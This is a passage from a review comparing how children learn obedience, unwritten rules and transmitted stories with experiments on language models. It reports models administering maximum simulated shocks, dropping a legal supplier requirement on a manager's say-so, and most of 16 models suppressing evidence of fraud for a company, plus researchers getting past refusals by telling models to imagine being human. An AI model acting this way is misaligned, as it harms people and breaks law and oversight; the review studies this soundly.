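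The researchers suggest that the models treated agreeableness as a sign of how good or evil the teacher was. An agreeable person in Milgram's laboratory is kind to the learner but also finds it hard to defy the experimenter, and the models' responses seem to reflect only the kindness. Another explanation for results like this, from *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026), is that a sentence about a character's personality may simply work as an instruction.

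Bose also warns that refusals can distort such comparisons. In one of Bose's experiments, a model refused up to 24% of the time in some conditions and never in others, so the remaining answers came from differently filtered samples. Zakazov and colleagues had to leave out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it kept responding with apologies that it could not pretend.

### Models as the teacher

In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) gave the orders to the model itself. They tested 11 open models in May 2026, using a scripted experimenter, a scripted learner, and a panel of 12 buttons. If the model refused, the experimenter insisted, up to five times per run.

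Most models did not obey in the condition closest to Milgram's, although the paper's title suggests that most did. Each of the 11 models had 30 runs. Six never pressed the last button, two pressed it once each, and the other three pressed it 15, 20 and 28 times. Overall, the models pressed it in 65 of 330 runs, or 20%, whereas 65% of Milgram's participants did. The three obedient models were fairly small, but so were some of those that never pressed it. Kimi K2.5 did not press it in any of its 240 runs across the eight conditions.

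Models were more likely to resist the authority when they could still see their own earlier objections. In the condition closest to Milgram's, DeepSeek-V3 never reached the last button, but when the researchers removed its comments from the conversation and left only its choices, it reached the last button in 18 of 30 runs. This resembles Deutsch and Gerard's finding that students resisted the group better after writing down and signing their own answers. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suggest a simpler mechanism, which is that the model continues the pattern set by a long row of button presses. If so, some of the apparent obedience is the same kind of repetition that complicates the tests of conformity.

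Scoring also affects how obedient the model appears. About 40% of gpt-oss-20B's responses in the condition closest to Milgram's were in the wrong format, so the software discarded them and prompted the model again. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think most of these were refusals. If they are right, the model sometimes counted as obedient after it had tried to refuse. Milgram's own results have a related problem. Pihlakas and Dagohoy cite a 2026 reanalysis by Kaposi and Sumeghy, in which participants who followed orders to give shocks up to 450 volts still broke the rules of the memory test in nearly half of their shock sequences, for instance by reading out questions over the learner's protests.

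Another team found much more obedience. In Calcalist's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, an interview from July 2026, the brain researcher Ziv Ben-Zion describes an experiment with two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Kimi. In 79% of 80 runs, the model continued to 450 volts. Afterwards the models rated stronger shocks as less moral than weaker ones, and Ben-Zion concludes that they knew right from wrong and obeyed anyway. However, when a model declined because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine that it was human. Those runs are therefore more like the story about Ms. Wagner, and continuing to 450 volts is a fair prediction of what a human would do.

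### The rank of the person asking

Post-training makes all of these results hard to interpret, because developers train assistants to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. In a Milgram prompt, the experimenter's orders are also the model's instructions, so a model that presses the button may only be doing its task rather than deferring to a scientist, and a model that refuses may only be applying its safety training. A model's overall level of obedience is therefore weak evidence about a social learning bias. A more informative test keeps the request the same and changes who makes it.

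Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, did this with six models and 14 pairs of jobs, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous-chef. Two agents running on the same model played the two roles. In some conversations, one agent tried to change the other's mind on a subject such as nuclear power, which tests belief. In others, one made a request that an assistant ought to refuse, which tests obedience. GPT-5 judged the results, as percentages of conversations:

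| Model | Persuaded by junior | Persuaded by senior | Complied with junior | Complied with senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 26.6 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0 | 30.9 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3 | 24.7 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9 | 18.5 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5 | 23.2 | 6.1 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 5.2 | 7.4 |

Seniority increased both persuasion and compliance in every case. On average, it raised the rate of persuasion by about a fifth and the rate of compliance by about two fifths, so it had a proportionally larger effect on what the models did than on what they accepted. The models still refused around nine in ten of the harmful requests, whoever made them. In a further comparison of small and large models from three families, the large ones responded less to rank, and a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters complied no more with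 seniors than with juniors.

Deference to the person asking is only one possible explanation of the gap. Swapping the ranks also changed the model's role, from a teacher answering the principal to the principal answering a teacher. A model playing a principal may refuse more often because principals are supposed to be responsible. The judge is another weak point, since it agreed with human raters only about 80% of the time and the gaps in compliance were only two to four percentage points.

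In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini says that the models are "simply copying what's happening in the dynamics of the real conversation". That is plausible, but the study can't show that the effect comes from human text, because it compared only models that had already had some post-training. The models also followed the prompt far more than they followed any character. When the prompt described the effect of status on compliance and told the model not to show it, GPT-5 complied with at most 0.3% of the harmful requests from characters of either rank.

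The strength of the authority made no consistent difference in the discussions of leaf blowers and similar policies. YS found average conformity between 80% and 88%, whether the agents heard that a few people had casually mentioned the policy or that an executive had ordered it. But the agents already had instructions to fit in, so an executive's order could do little to raise conformity further.

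### When the boss contradicts the rule

A boy who has adopted the rule about sharing will keep to it even if his father says he needn't. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) put 12 models in a similar position. Each acted as a purchasing assistant for a simulated company and had to choose a printer toner supplier. Certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others, but a note from the legal department said that a state regulation now required them for purchases over $1,000. With this wording, which mentioned no penalty, ten of the 12 models always chose a certified supplier.

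For some models, this depended on the note being phrased as a command. When it merely reported that the state had enacted such a regulation, the share of certified choices fell from 100% to 40% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 32% for Gemma 4 31B, whereas Qwen 3.5 Flash stayed at 100%. (These are rough figures, based on at most 25 attempts each.)

The researchers also kept the command but added that audits were unlikely and the fine was small. Seven models still chose a certified supplier more than 90% of the time, but Gemini 3 Flash did so only 34% of the time. It behaved as the child in Alexander's example would after learning that getting caught is bad, but not that stealing is wrong. With the neutral wording and a weak penalty, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but this rose to 92% when it learned that another company had been fined.

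A superior's word had an even larger effect. The researchers tested a manager's permission to use any supplier at four levels of penalty, and in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and penalty, the model stopped choosing certified suppliers entirely. When the board had adopted a policy of cutting costs, five models chose a certified supplier in at most 4% of attempts, however large the fine. These models acted as if the company's authority could override the law. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau and Fung, April 2026) reports a more serious scenario, in which most of 16 models suppressed evidence of fraud and harm to serve a company's interests, though some firmly resisted.

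Okamoto and colleagues suggest that two aims of post-training, helping the user and respecting laws and norms, conflict here, and that a word from the boss makes models favour helping. This is a reasonable guess, but developers' descriptions of their training did not predict which models would follow the rule.

### Orders that children reject

Young children don't treat an adult's word as the source of every rule. The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel distinguished moral rules, such as not hitting, from conventions, such as what to call a teacher. When Judith Smetana interviewed preschoolers about both in the early 1980s, they tended to say that hitting would be wrong even if the school had no rule against it, but were more willing to accept breaking a convention if there were no rule. In a study by Marta Laupa and Turiel, schoolchildren thought that pupils should obey an order to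 stop fighting, including one from a child the school had put in charge. They rejected an order to keep fighting, even from an adult in authority.

Children seem to judge some orders by the harm they would do, so a general readiness to obey may not be enough to replace whatever they bring to learning. Turiel thought that children learn to judge harm from experiences such as seeing someone cry after being hit, so the ability need not be inborn. It lets them accept a convention on an adult's word and still reject an order to hurt someone.

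Assistants also refuse most harmful requests, even from a principal or a head chef. This looks like the children's judgement, but developers train assistants on just such requests, so refusals alone don't show that a model learned the distinction in a similar way. Harmless orders would be a better test. Laupa and Turiel found that children generally limit a principal's authority to the school. Similarly, a head chef can tell the sous-chef to start the sauce again, but has no authority to tell a laboratory technician to relabel samples. If Vijjini and colleagues' pairs were mixed in this way, a model that understands legitimate authority should comply less with the chef in the laboratory, while one that responds only to rank should comply equally in both places. Safety training would have little effect on the result because neither order is dangerous.

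We would also need to observe what the model does, not only what it says about a story. Smetana, Laupa and Turiel asked children for judgements, but people are much better at recognising a wrong order than at refusing one. Almost nobody expected Milgram's participants to continue to 450 volts. When Shanab and Yahya ran a version of his experiment with Jordanian children aged 6 to 16 in the 1970s, nearly three quarters went to the end. The models in Ben-Zion's study also gave the strongest shocks and then condemned them.

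## Inferring a group's unwritten rules

Nobody tells children most of a group's rules, so they infer them from what people do, like the four-year-old who objected to a visitor sitting in the father's chair. A model that joins an office or a hospital ward would have to do something similar, since nobody there writes down everything that counts as acceptable.

### Why children copy useless steps

Overimitation, or copying even the useless steps of a demonstration, may be an early form of inferring unwritten rules. In 2007, Derek Lyons and colleagues reported that the habit is hard to break. They first praised three- to five-year-olds for pointing out an adult's silly actions, such as tapping a jar with a feather before opening it. An adult then used a mixture of useful and useless steps to get a toy out of an unfamiliar puzzle box. The children often copied the useless steps, even when they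 were in a hurry or had been warned not to. Lyons and colleagues concluded that when children watch an adult deliberately handle an unfamiliar object, they assume every step is part of how the object works.

Ben Kenward and colleagues doubted that children copy useless steps because they think the steps are necessary. When they asked five-year-olds about a useless step, most did not say it was necessary, but most did say so about a similar step that was. In a later experiment by Kenward, a puppet left out the useless step. Most of the three- and five-year-olds protested, even after the puppet had reached its goal. If they had only thought that the step made the box work, they would have had no reason to protest by then. Kenward's explanation is that the children had learned a rule about how the task should be done.

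Children may also copy to get along with the adult. Mark Nielsen and Cornelia Blank had preschoolers watch two adults open the same box, one with useless steps and one without. One of the adults then left the room, and the other handed over the box. The children copied the useless steps only when the adult who had used them stayed.

These explanations can each be true of different children, or of the same child with different boxes. But the protests are hard to explain unless the children had inferred a rule, because a child who only misunderstood the mechanism or wanted to please the adult would have no reason to correct a puppet.

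Children also protest when someone breaks the rules of a game. Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues had an adult teach two- and three-year-olds a simple game, which a puppet then joined and played wrongly. The children objected, the three-year-olds more explicitly, but they objected less when the same action was not a mistake in the game. Marco Schmidt, Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello found that three-year-olds inferred a rule just from seeing an adult perform an action as if it were familiar, rather than made up on the spot. The adult didn't have to teach them or use words like "should". This is a problem for natural pedagogy, since the children inferred a general rule even when nobody was teaching them.

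### Knowing rules and learning them

Language models already know many everyday rules. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used scenarios that combined 37 kinds of behaviour, such as laughing or reading, with 15 settings, such as a bus or a job interview. Each of 555 Americans rated how appropriate 50 of the scenarios were, from 0 to 9. The researchers then asked models to predict the average rating for every scenario, and compared their errors with how far each person's ratings were from the average.

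GPT-4.5's predictions were off by 0.68 points on average, closer than those of any of the 555 people. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were each closer than at least 98% of the people. When the researchers rounded the models' predictions to whole numbers, the only ratings people could give, all four models were still closer than at least 96%.

The comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average rating while people gave their own opinions. Someone who dislikes singing on buses can rate it below the average without being mistaken about what others think. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference but argue that a person's rating is mostly an estimate of a shared standard.

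The models also tended to make the same mistakes. All four rated the acceptability of mumbling at the cinema too low, perhaps because "mumble" usually has negative connotations, although mumbling is the most considerate way to talk during a film. Three rated reading in church as much less acceptable than people did, probably because people had prayer books and scripture in mind.

These results show how much a model can learn about manners in training, but not whether it can learn a rule that wasn't in its training. Similarly, a pupil who knows general manners still has to find out what people at a new school object to.

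### Sanctions as evidence and as motive

A sanction is any sign that behaviour is acceptable or unacceptable. It gives a newcomer evidence of what the rule is, and it may also give them a reason to follow it.

Suppose a girl joins a youth club where everyone takes off their shoes at the door and hangs their coat on the left-hand hooks. She assumes that one of these is a rule and the other just a habit, and gives each possibility 50%. Watching more members doesn't help, because they all do both. Then a boy takes off his shoes but hangs his coat on the right, and someone frowns at him. If the rule is about coats, the chance of a frown is, say, 80%. If it is about shoes, he has broken nothing, but people frown for other reasons too, so the chance is 10%. By Bayes' rule,

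P(coats | frown) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

A lack of sanction is also evidence. Next, a member hangs her coat on the left but keeps her shoes on, and nobody reacts. The chance of no reaction is 20% if the rule is about shoes and 90% if it is about coats, so the probability that the rule is about coats rises to 97%. The girl has learned this without doing anything wrong herself.

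A learner can sometimes infer a rule before anyone breaks it. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents, not based on language models, that gather apples in a simulated world. Each agent assumes that the others follow a shared set of rules and otherwise look after their own interests. When others walk past apples in someone else's territory, the agent can suspect a rule, because self-interest would not explain leaving the apples. Similarly, if the left-hand hooks were at the far end of a cold corridor, the girl could suspect a rule about coats just from seeing people use them. These agents needed far less experience than earlier ones that learned from sanctions by trial and error.

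Knowing the rule does not make the girl keep it. Oldenburg and Tan therefore give their agents a separate motive. For a single rule, it works like this:

value of an action = the agent's own reward − P(the rule holds) × cost of breaking it

The penalty is how much the agent minds breaking a rule it believes in, whether or not anyone sees. Suppose using the nearer, right-hand hooks is worth 1 to the girl, and the penalty for breaking a rule is 1.5. When she thinks a rule against using those hooks is 50% likely, the expected penalty is 0.75, so she uses them. After the frown it is about 1.33, so she switches to the left. A girl who didn't mind breaking rules would learn just as much from the frown but keep using the right-hand hooks. If she minded only the frowns, she would use the left-hand hooks when someone was looking, much like the child in Alexander's example who learns only not to get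 caught.

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) think that a theory of norms can do without such incentives. They propose that people act by completing patterns, much as a language model completes text. When the girl sees the hooks, she in effect asks what someone like her does in a place like this, and does it. People influence each other's answers partly through sanctions, which in this theory range from prison to a frown or gossip. They do not deny that incentives matter, but they think pattern completion explains the same behaviour more simply.

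If they are right, the substitution claim becomes much easier to defend. A model that had learned what an assistant like itself does in a given group would need no further motive, because people have none either. However, their theory starts with an adult who has already absorbed a culture. They deliberately leave open how nature and upbringing produce such a person, and the substitution claim depends on that. It is also hard for the theory to explain people who know exactly what a group expects and do something else. One can always say that they are completing a different pattern, such as the rebel's, but then it is hard to see what behaviour would count against the theory.

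### A newcomer that nobody answers

Three experiments from 2026 test whether language models can pick up a rule from a group that already has one, rather than settle on new conventions among themselves. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, wrote 48 arbitrary rules for messages. Most required a feature such as a dagger symbol, exactly three paragraphs or a farewell at the end. Ten used invented words, such as "drendal" for "and". A model could not know from its training which rules a group would enforce.

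The group consisted of two copies of GPT-5 nano that had been given the rule. The newcomer was Gemma 3 4B, a small model with 4 billion weights. The three models debated 50 difficult multiple-choice questions, each for several rounds. If the newcomer's latest message followed the rule, the two members shared their reasoning with it. Otherwise, they replied only "No response." The newcomer got more questions right when it could read their reasoning, so it had a strong incentive to learn the rule. It mostly watched the members talk to each other in the early debates, then gradually took part more.

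At first, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates to learn from. It rarely followed the rule, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. Claude Sonnet, a far more capable model, also mostly failed with only this record. However, the newcomer's instructions never mentioned a rule. They pointed it towards politeness rather than daggers, telling it to find constructive ways to restart the conversation if others were unwilling to engage.

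The researchers then added what they call a normative module, a second step in which a model rewrites the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four versions:

- Direct Edit changes the message to fit the patterns in past conversations, without stating any rule.
- Infer + Edit first describes the rule in a sentence or two, then applies it.
- Contrastive compares the members' messages with newcomer messages that got no proper answer.
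- Theory of Mind keeps notes on what each member seems to believe the rule is.

The modules helped a great deal, but unevenly. Direct Edit did best, producing messages that followed the rule about 61% of the time. Results also depended on the model inside the module. Gemma 4 31B averaged 69% across the modules, while Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 nano averaged about 35%. The gap was wider with Infer + Edit, at 63% for Gemma, 12% for GPT-5 nano and 6% for Qwen.

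Some of these failures have little to do with understanding the group. The success rate was 61% for rules that required adding a symbol or set phrase, but only 17% for rules that required using a word an exact number of times. A model may correctly infer that it should write "drendal" for every "and" but still miss one. It is harder to explain why Qwen3 8B, using Direct Edit, began its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the rule, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time under an otherwise identical rule.

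Next, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members habits that nobody enforced, such as always including a star. The modules that kept the rule best also copied the most habits, whereas a newcomer with good judgement would keep the rule and ignore the habits. In one case the rule was only to include a lightning bolt, but the Theory of Mind module inferred that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Contrastive and Theory of Mind, the two modules designed to attend to sanctions, still copied habits, though somewhat less than the others.

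The link between good rule-following and copying is weaker evidence than it looks, because the more a module changes the newcomer's message, the higher it will score on both, regardless of what it understands. Stronger evidence is that many of the models copied the habits more often than they kept the rule. But copying carried no penalty at this stage, so a newcomer that couldn't tell which of four quirks got it an answer could safely adopt all four.

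The researchers therefore made copying a disadvantage. They limited messages to 200 words, told both the newcomer and the module about the limit, and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. A selective learner would have dropped these habits and kept the rule. With Gemma 4 31B, the best of the models, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues infer that the copying continued and used up the word limit, which is the most likely explanation.

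They contrast this with an experiment by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues, in which preschoolers copied fewer useless steps when copying had a drawback. The difference between children and models may be less sharp than this suggests, because the children in Lyons's experiment kept copying despite time pressure and a warning. Wynn and colleagues also assume that children copy useless steps because they think the steps are rules, which not all psychologists accept.

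### Rules in a simulated café

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models in a world where breaking a rule is physically easy. A newcomer moves around a grid representing a café, along with at least five other figures in orange, green or blue shirts. It has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. One of 50 hidden rules applies to everyone, for example that nobody may leave by the left door, that people may move only on even-numbered turns, or that the queue at the counter must zigzag. Whenever a figure breaks the rule, a red cross appears on it for one turn.

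The newcomer has 200 turns to learn. After each turn, it writes down what it thinks the rule is. The researchers then hold its last belief fixed and test the newcomer in the same café and in another setting, such as a library or a bank. The shortest route always breaks the rule, so a newcomer cannot follow the rule by luck. The table gives the share of tests in which the newcomer reached both goals without breaking the rule.

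| Newcomer | Same café | Other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, the best of four small models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| People, best result for each rule | 88.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently follow most of the rules once it knew them, so its main difficulty was discovering them. The human figure is less useful for comparison because Li and colleagues counted only the best performance on each rule. Fifty people tried two rules each, from a set of 25. The aim was to show that people can solve the tasks, not to measure how well a typical person does.

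The models learned mainly from their own mistakes. Their beliefs improved most after they received a red cross themselves, less after someone else did, and hardly at all after others moved without getting one. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol believed that nobody may move within six squares of a person from another group. Over the next 56 turns, other figures made 173 such moves without a penalty, but the model gave up the belief only when it got a cross itself. The girl at the youth club, by contrast, learned from seeing a member keep her shoes on and get no reaction. Most people in the experiment said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and their own experience.

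The prompts may explain part of this. They describe the newcomer's own penalties in words and keep a record of several, whereas another figure's penalty appears only as a small cross in a picture, for one turn. A fairer comparison would record both the same way.

Extra training helped little. Li and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to choose permissible moves and to judge whether other figures' moves broke the rule. Its accuracy at judging moves rose from 53% to 84% on rules it had not seen in training. But when it had to learn such a rule by itself in the café, it succeeded in only 13.7% of tests, up from zero, and its beliefs still hardly changed in response to what others did.

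The researchers also trained simple networks from scratch, one for each rule, using only rewards and penalties. Without penalties, one type of network always reached its goals in the café but broke the rule in 93% of tests. With penalties for breaking the rule and for collisions, it stood still for more than half of its turns and reached its goals while keeping the rule in only 8% of tests. The penalties strongly affected how these networks behaved but taught them very little about what the rule was, so they mostly learned to avoid doing things.

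NormGym also tests for copying, and its result partly conflicts with that of Wynn and colleagues. The researchers took eight rules on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored perfectly and gave all the other figures an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every step. The model still scored perfectly on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the rule. But on one of the other two, it inferred rules about queueing and giving way from the pauses.

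Several differences could explain the conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model than those in the modules, and the test included only rules that it had already mastered. Pausing also slowed it down, while adding a star to a message has no such drawback. But even strong models in NormGym inferred rules that did not exist. Claude Opus 5 often ended with four or more rules on its list, and 43% of all the rules it listed were invented, such as bans on entering certain areas. The modules in the debates likewise found the real rule along with several imaginary ones.

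### Rules in a group chat

In the café, the newcomer was told that there might be a rule and asked to work it out. Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) gave no such hint in *SCENE*. They put a model into a group chat with three or four other participants, all played by Gemini 3 Flash, and told it only to respond naturally. The others followed one of 14 hidden rules, which came in opposing pairs. For example, participants expected a one-line answer in one chat and a full explanation in another. A model that always wrote in the same style would therefore do well in only one of the two chats.

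When the model broke the rule, the others could sanction it by ignoring it, posting a row of disapproving emojis, mockingly imitating its message or saying directly what was wrong. Another copy of Gemini 3 Flash then judged whether the model made amends within three turns, for example by apologising or changing its style. Six models took part in 1,000 chats each. Claude Opus 4.7 made amends after 84% of sanctions and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 80%, while the four open-weight models ranged from 58% for Mistral Medium 3.1 to 72% for Gemma 3 27B. Models made amends most often after direct criticism (80%) and least often after mockery (61%).

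These judgements call for some caution. In one sample chat about a software bug, the rule was to answer briefly. Claude Opus 4.7 broke it with a 15-word sentence, which the next speaker ignored. The judge counted the model's next message as a correction, although it was longer.

The two leading models also learned from watching. The more often the others had demonstrated the rule before the model first broke it, the less often the model broke it afterwards. The correlation was −0.33 for Claude Opus 4.7 and −0.24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but close to zero for the four weaker models. Easy chats could produce a similar pattern, because a model whose usual style almost fits the rule will break it rarely, and only after seeing many demonstrations. But if that were the explanation, the weaker models would probably have shown the pattern too.

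This seems to contradict NormGym, where models gained almost nothing from watching others obey. The results probably differ because the chat rules were familiar. Models are trained on conversations in which people are terse, formal or darkly funny, so they only have to recognise which kind of conversation this is. In NormGym they have to learn rules that their training didn't cover, such as that people in this café may move only on even-numbered turns.

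The models' friendly manner could also keep them from following a group's rules. Across the six models, 99% of behaviour complied when the group used first names, but only 64% when it used titles and surnames. All six tended to be too casual. This manner plausibly comes from post-training, and it often influenced the models more than the rest of the group's behaviour did.

### Ability or readiness

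A newcomer can fail to learn a rule because it draws poor conclusions from the evidence or because it never suspects that there is a rule. Suppose the girl at the youth club had thought it 98% likely that there was no rule, leaving 1% each for coats and shoes. If the chance of a stray frown is again 10%, the first frown would raise the probability of the coat rule only to about 7%. Her reasoning would be as good as before, but she would need to see three frowns before the probability passed 80%. The three-year-olds who objected to the puppet behaved as if they were almost certain from the start that there was a right way to do things.

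NormGym mostly shows that the models lack the ability to infer unwritten rules. They knew they were looking for a rule, had 200 turns to find it, and could usually follow it once told what it was. Yet the best model succeeded in little more than half of the tests. Claude Opus 5 listed many rules that didn't exist, so the problem was not that the models were too slow to suspect a rule.

The debates suggest that the newcomer also lacked the inclination to imitate the group. With only its memory and no mention of a rule, even Claude Sonnet mostly failed to do something as simple as adding a symbol that both of the others always used. The most successful module wasn't told about a rule either, but it copied the symbol when simply instructed to make the message consistent with how the others communicated, so the necessary information was available. In the chats, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 and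 Gemini 3.1 Pro adjusted to the group without any hint, at least when the rule was of a familiar kind.

To separate the two properly, researchers would have to test the same model twice on the same unfamiliar rule, once with a warning that the group has rules and once without. If the warning made a large difference, developers could supply much of the missing readiness to look for rules by adding a sentence to the prompt. A model that looks for rules only when prompted would still lack the child's bias, because children look for them without being told to.

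None of the three experiments measured whether models enforce a rule on others. In children, such enforcement is the best evidence that they regard the rule as binding. In NormGym the newcomer can only move or wait, so it cannot protest. In some of the chats, another participant broke the rule before the model first spoke, but the scores cover only the model's own behaviour. A protest would be more informative than compliance, because a newcomer in the debates gets help for following the rule but would gain nothing by correcting someone else.

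## What changes when stories and habits pass from model to model

A girl explaining to a newer child where their youth club hangs its coats may leave something out or add something of her own, and the newer child then learns her version. If many people in a row make similar small changes, a group's stories and habits come to reflect what its members find easy to notice, remember and repeat. Psychologists use this effect to find biases too weak to show up in one person, and researchers now do the same with language models.

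### The transmission chain

In what psychologists now call a transmission chain, each participant's output becomes the next participant's input, as in the children's game of telephone. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett made the method known with his book *Remembering* (1932). One person read a story and wrote it down from memory, a second person did the same with the first one's version, and so on. In Bartlett's best-known story, a Native American tale about a battle with ghosts, English readers tended to turn the canoes into boats. According to *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Bartlett described how people simplified the material, emphasised particular details, and made the rest fit what they already knew.

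One retelling may show very little of the change that builds up over many. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* reviews experiments in which adults learned a small invented language from examples and then produced the examples for the next learner. Each chain began with a language that contained unpredictable variation. Each adult had only a weak tendency to make the language more regular, but by the end of the chains the unpredictable variation had gone.

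### Where a chain of learners ends up

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) modeled a chain in which each learner picks up a language from the one before. Each learner's biases are represented by a prior, the probability it gives each possible language before hearing anything. The learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule when it hears the previous learner speak. It then samples a language from the updated probabilities, so it adopts a language it considers 70% likely 70% of the time. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, in the long run, the probability that a learner uses a given language equals that language's prior probability.

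The same reasoning applies to habits. Suppose a club could have either of two customs, A or B, and every newcomer's prior gives A a probability of 0.8. Each newcomer watches the previous one once, and what the newcomer sees matches that person's real custom 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | newcomer sees A) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.973

P(A | newcomer sees B) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.308

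Someone who learns from a follower of A sees A nine times out of ten, and someone who learns from a follower of B sees it one time in ten. The chances of adopting A are therefore

after a follower of A: 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308 ≈ 0.906

after a follower of B: 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308 ≈ 0.374

So A gives way to B with probability 0.094, and B gives way to A with probability 0.374. In the long run the switches in each direction have to balance, which gives

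long-run share of A = 0.374 / (0.374 + 0.094) ≈ 0.8

Here too, the chance of finding A approaches the prior. Even if the first member follows B, it rises to 37% after one newcomer, 57% after two and almost 80% after ten.

Better evidence slows the chain down but does not change where it ends. If the evidence is right 99% of the time, a newcomer who learns from a follower of B adopts A less than 5% of the time, so an experimenter who tested newcomers one at a time would see almost faithful copying. If the chain starts at B, the probability of A takes about 11 newcomers to get halfway to 0.8 and about 70 to come within a percentage point of it.

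The result depends on several assumptions. If people copy perfectly, nobody ever switches and the chain stays where it began. The result also depends on learners sampling a custom rather than always adopting the one that seems more probable. If they always adopted the more probable one, a prior of 0.8 for A could lead to different outcomes depending on the evidence. With evidence that is right 90% of the time, learners adopt what they see, so the prior has no effect and A's long-run share is 0.5. With evidence that is right only 75% of the time, even a newcomer who sees B still thinks A more probable, so everyone adopts A from then on and its share is 1.

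The population also no longer matches the learners' prior when they learn from more than one person, as Smith (2009) showed in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*. In one simulation, learners had a prior of 0.6 for one of two languages and heard three utterances, each from a random member of the previous generation and each with a 5% chance of being wrong. When both languages started out equally common, 98% of the population ended up speaking the favoured one, instead of 60%. When fewer than about 45% spoke it at the start, the other language became dominant.

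This happens because each learner has to settle on one language and treats all three utterances as evidence about it. If two point to A and one to B, the learner concludes that the B was a mistake and counts the evidence as 19 to 1 for A (0.95/0.05), even though the speakers may have been split two to one. Smith points out that such a learner acts much like someone with a conformist bias, adopting the more common language more often than its share of the utterances. A population can therefore look conformist even if its members have no built-in bias towards majorities, and Smith warns that it is unsafe to infer learners' biases from the outcome of a chain.

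### ChatGPT retells five stories

The first well-known chains with a language model date from early 2023. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT material from five earlier experiments with people. They asked it to summarise a story, then to summarise that summary, and then to summarise the result. Each experiment had five of these three-step chains. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and counted how much of each kind of content remained. The table gives an example of what each experiment compared.

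| Content ChatGPT kept more of | Compared with | Difference in share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Fits gender stereotypes: a wife cooks for her husband's boss | Does not fit: she goes out for drinks with friends | 6 points |
| Negative: a traveller sits close to a man with a nasty cold | Positive: she gets a seat in business class | 12 points |
| Social: a student has an affair with a professor | Not social: the student wakes up late and misses a lecture | 32 points |
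| Threatening: a shoe's straps can cause sprained ankles | Merely negative or neutral: its fabric may smell | 52 points |
| Negative, social or biologically strange: hairs from a chin turn into spiders | Other content in two creation myths | 8 points |

All five results went in the same direction as in people. In its summaries, ChatGPT also tended to resolve ambiguous details negatively. For example, the man the traveller saw taking an old woman's bag could have been stealing it or helping her.

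Two differences suggest that ChatGPT's biases have different causes from people's. People in the original study retained gossip and other social information equally well, while ChatGPT clearly favoured gossip. People's early retellings also favoured details that broke the gender stereotype, and stereotypical details had the advantage only over the whole chain, whereas ChatGPT favoured stereotypical details from the first summary. Most of ChatGPT's changes came in that first summary, so Acerbi and Stubbersfield concede that the chain was not really necessary. This also means that the experiment did not reveal weak biases through repetition, which is the main strength of chains.

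Some of these preferences may simply reflect good summarising. An affair with a professor matters more to a story than a missed lecture, and a person asked to shorten the story would probably keep the affair too. In the shoe experiment, the statements were meant to help a friend who was thinking of buying the shoes, and anyone giving advice should mention sprained ankles before smells. *From Storytelling to Facebook*, a study of 1,080 British participants, partly avoids this problem because its attractive and neutral versions of a story differed in a single detail, such as whether contaminated faeces had caused a disease outbreak. The five experiments with ChatGPT compared different details within the same story, so the details could also differ in their importance to the plot.

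### Drift over fifty rewritings

Longer chains show changes that one summary does not. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps with six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B. They started from 20 human-written texts and told the models to either rephrase the text, write a new one inspired by it, or continue it. At each step they measured how toxic (rude or disrespectful), positive, difficult and long the text was.

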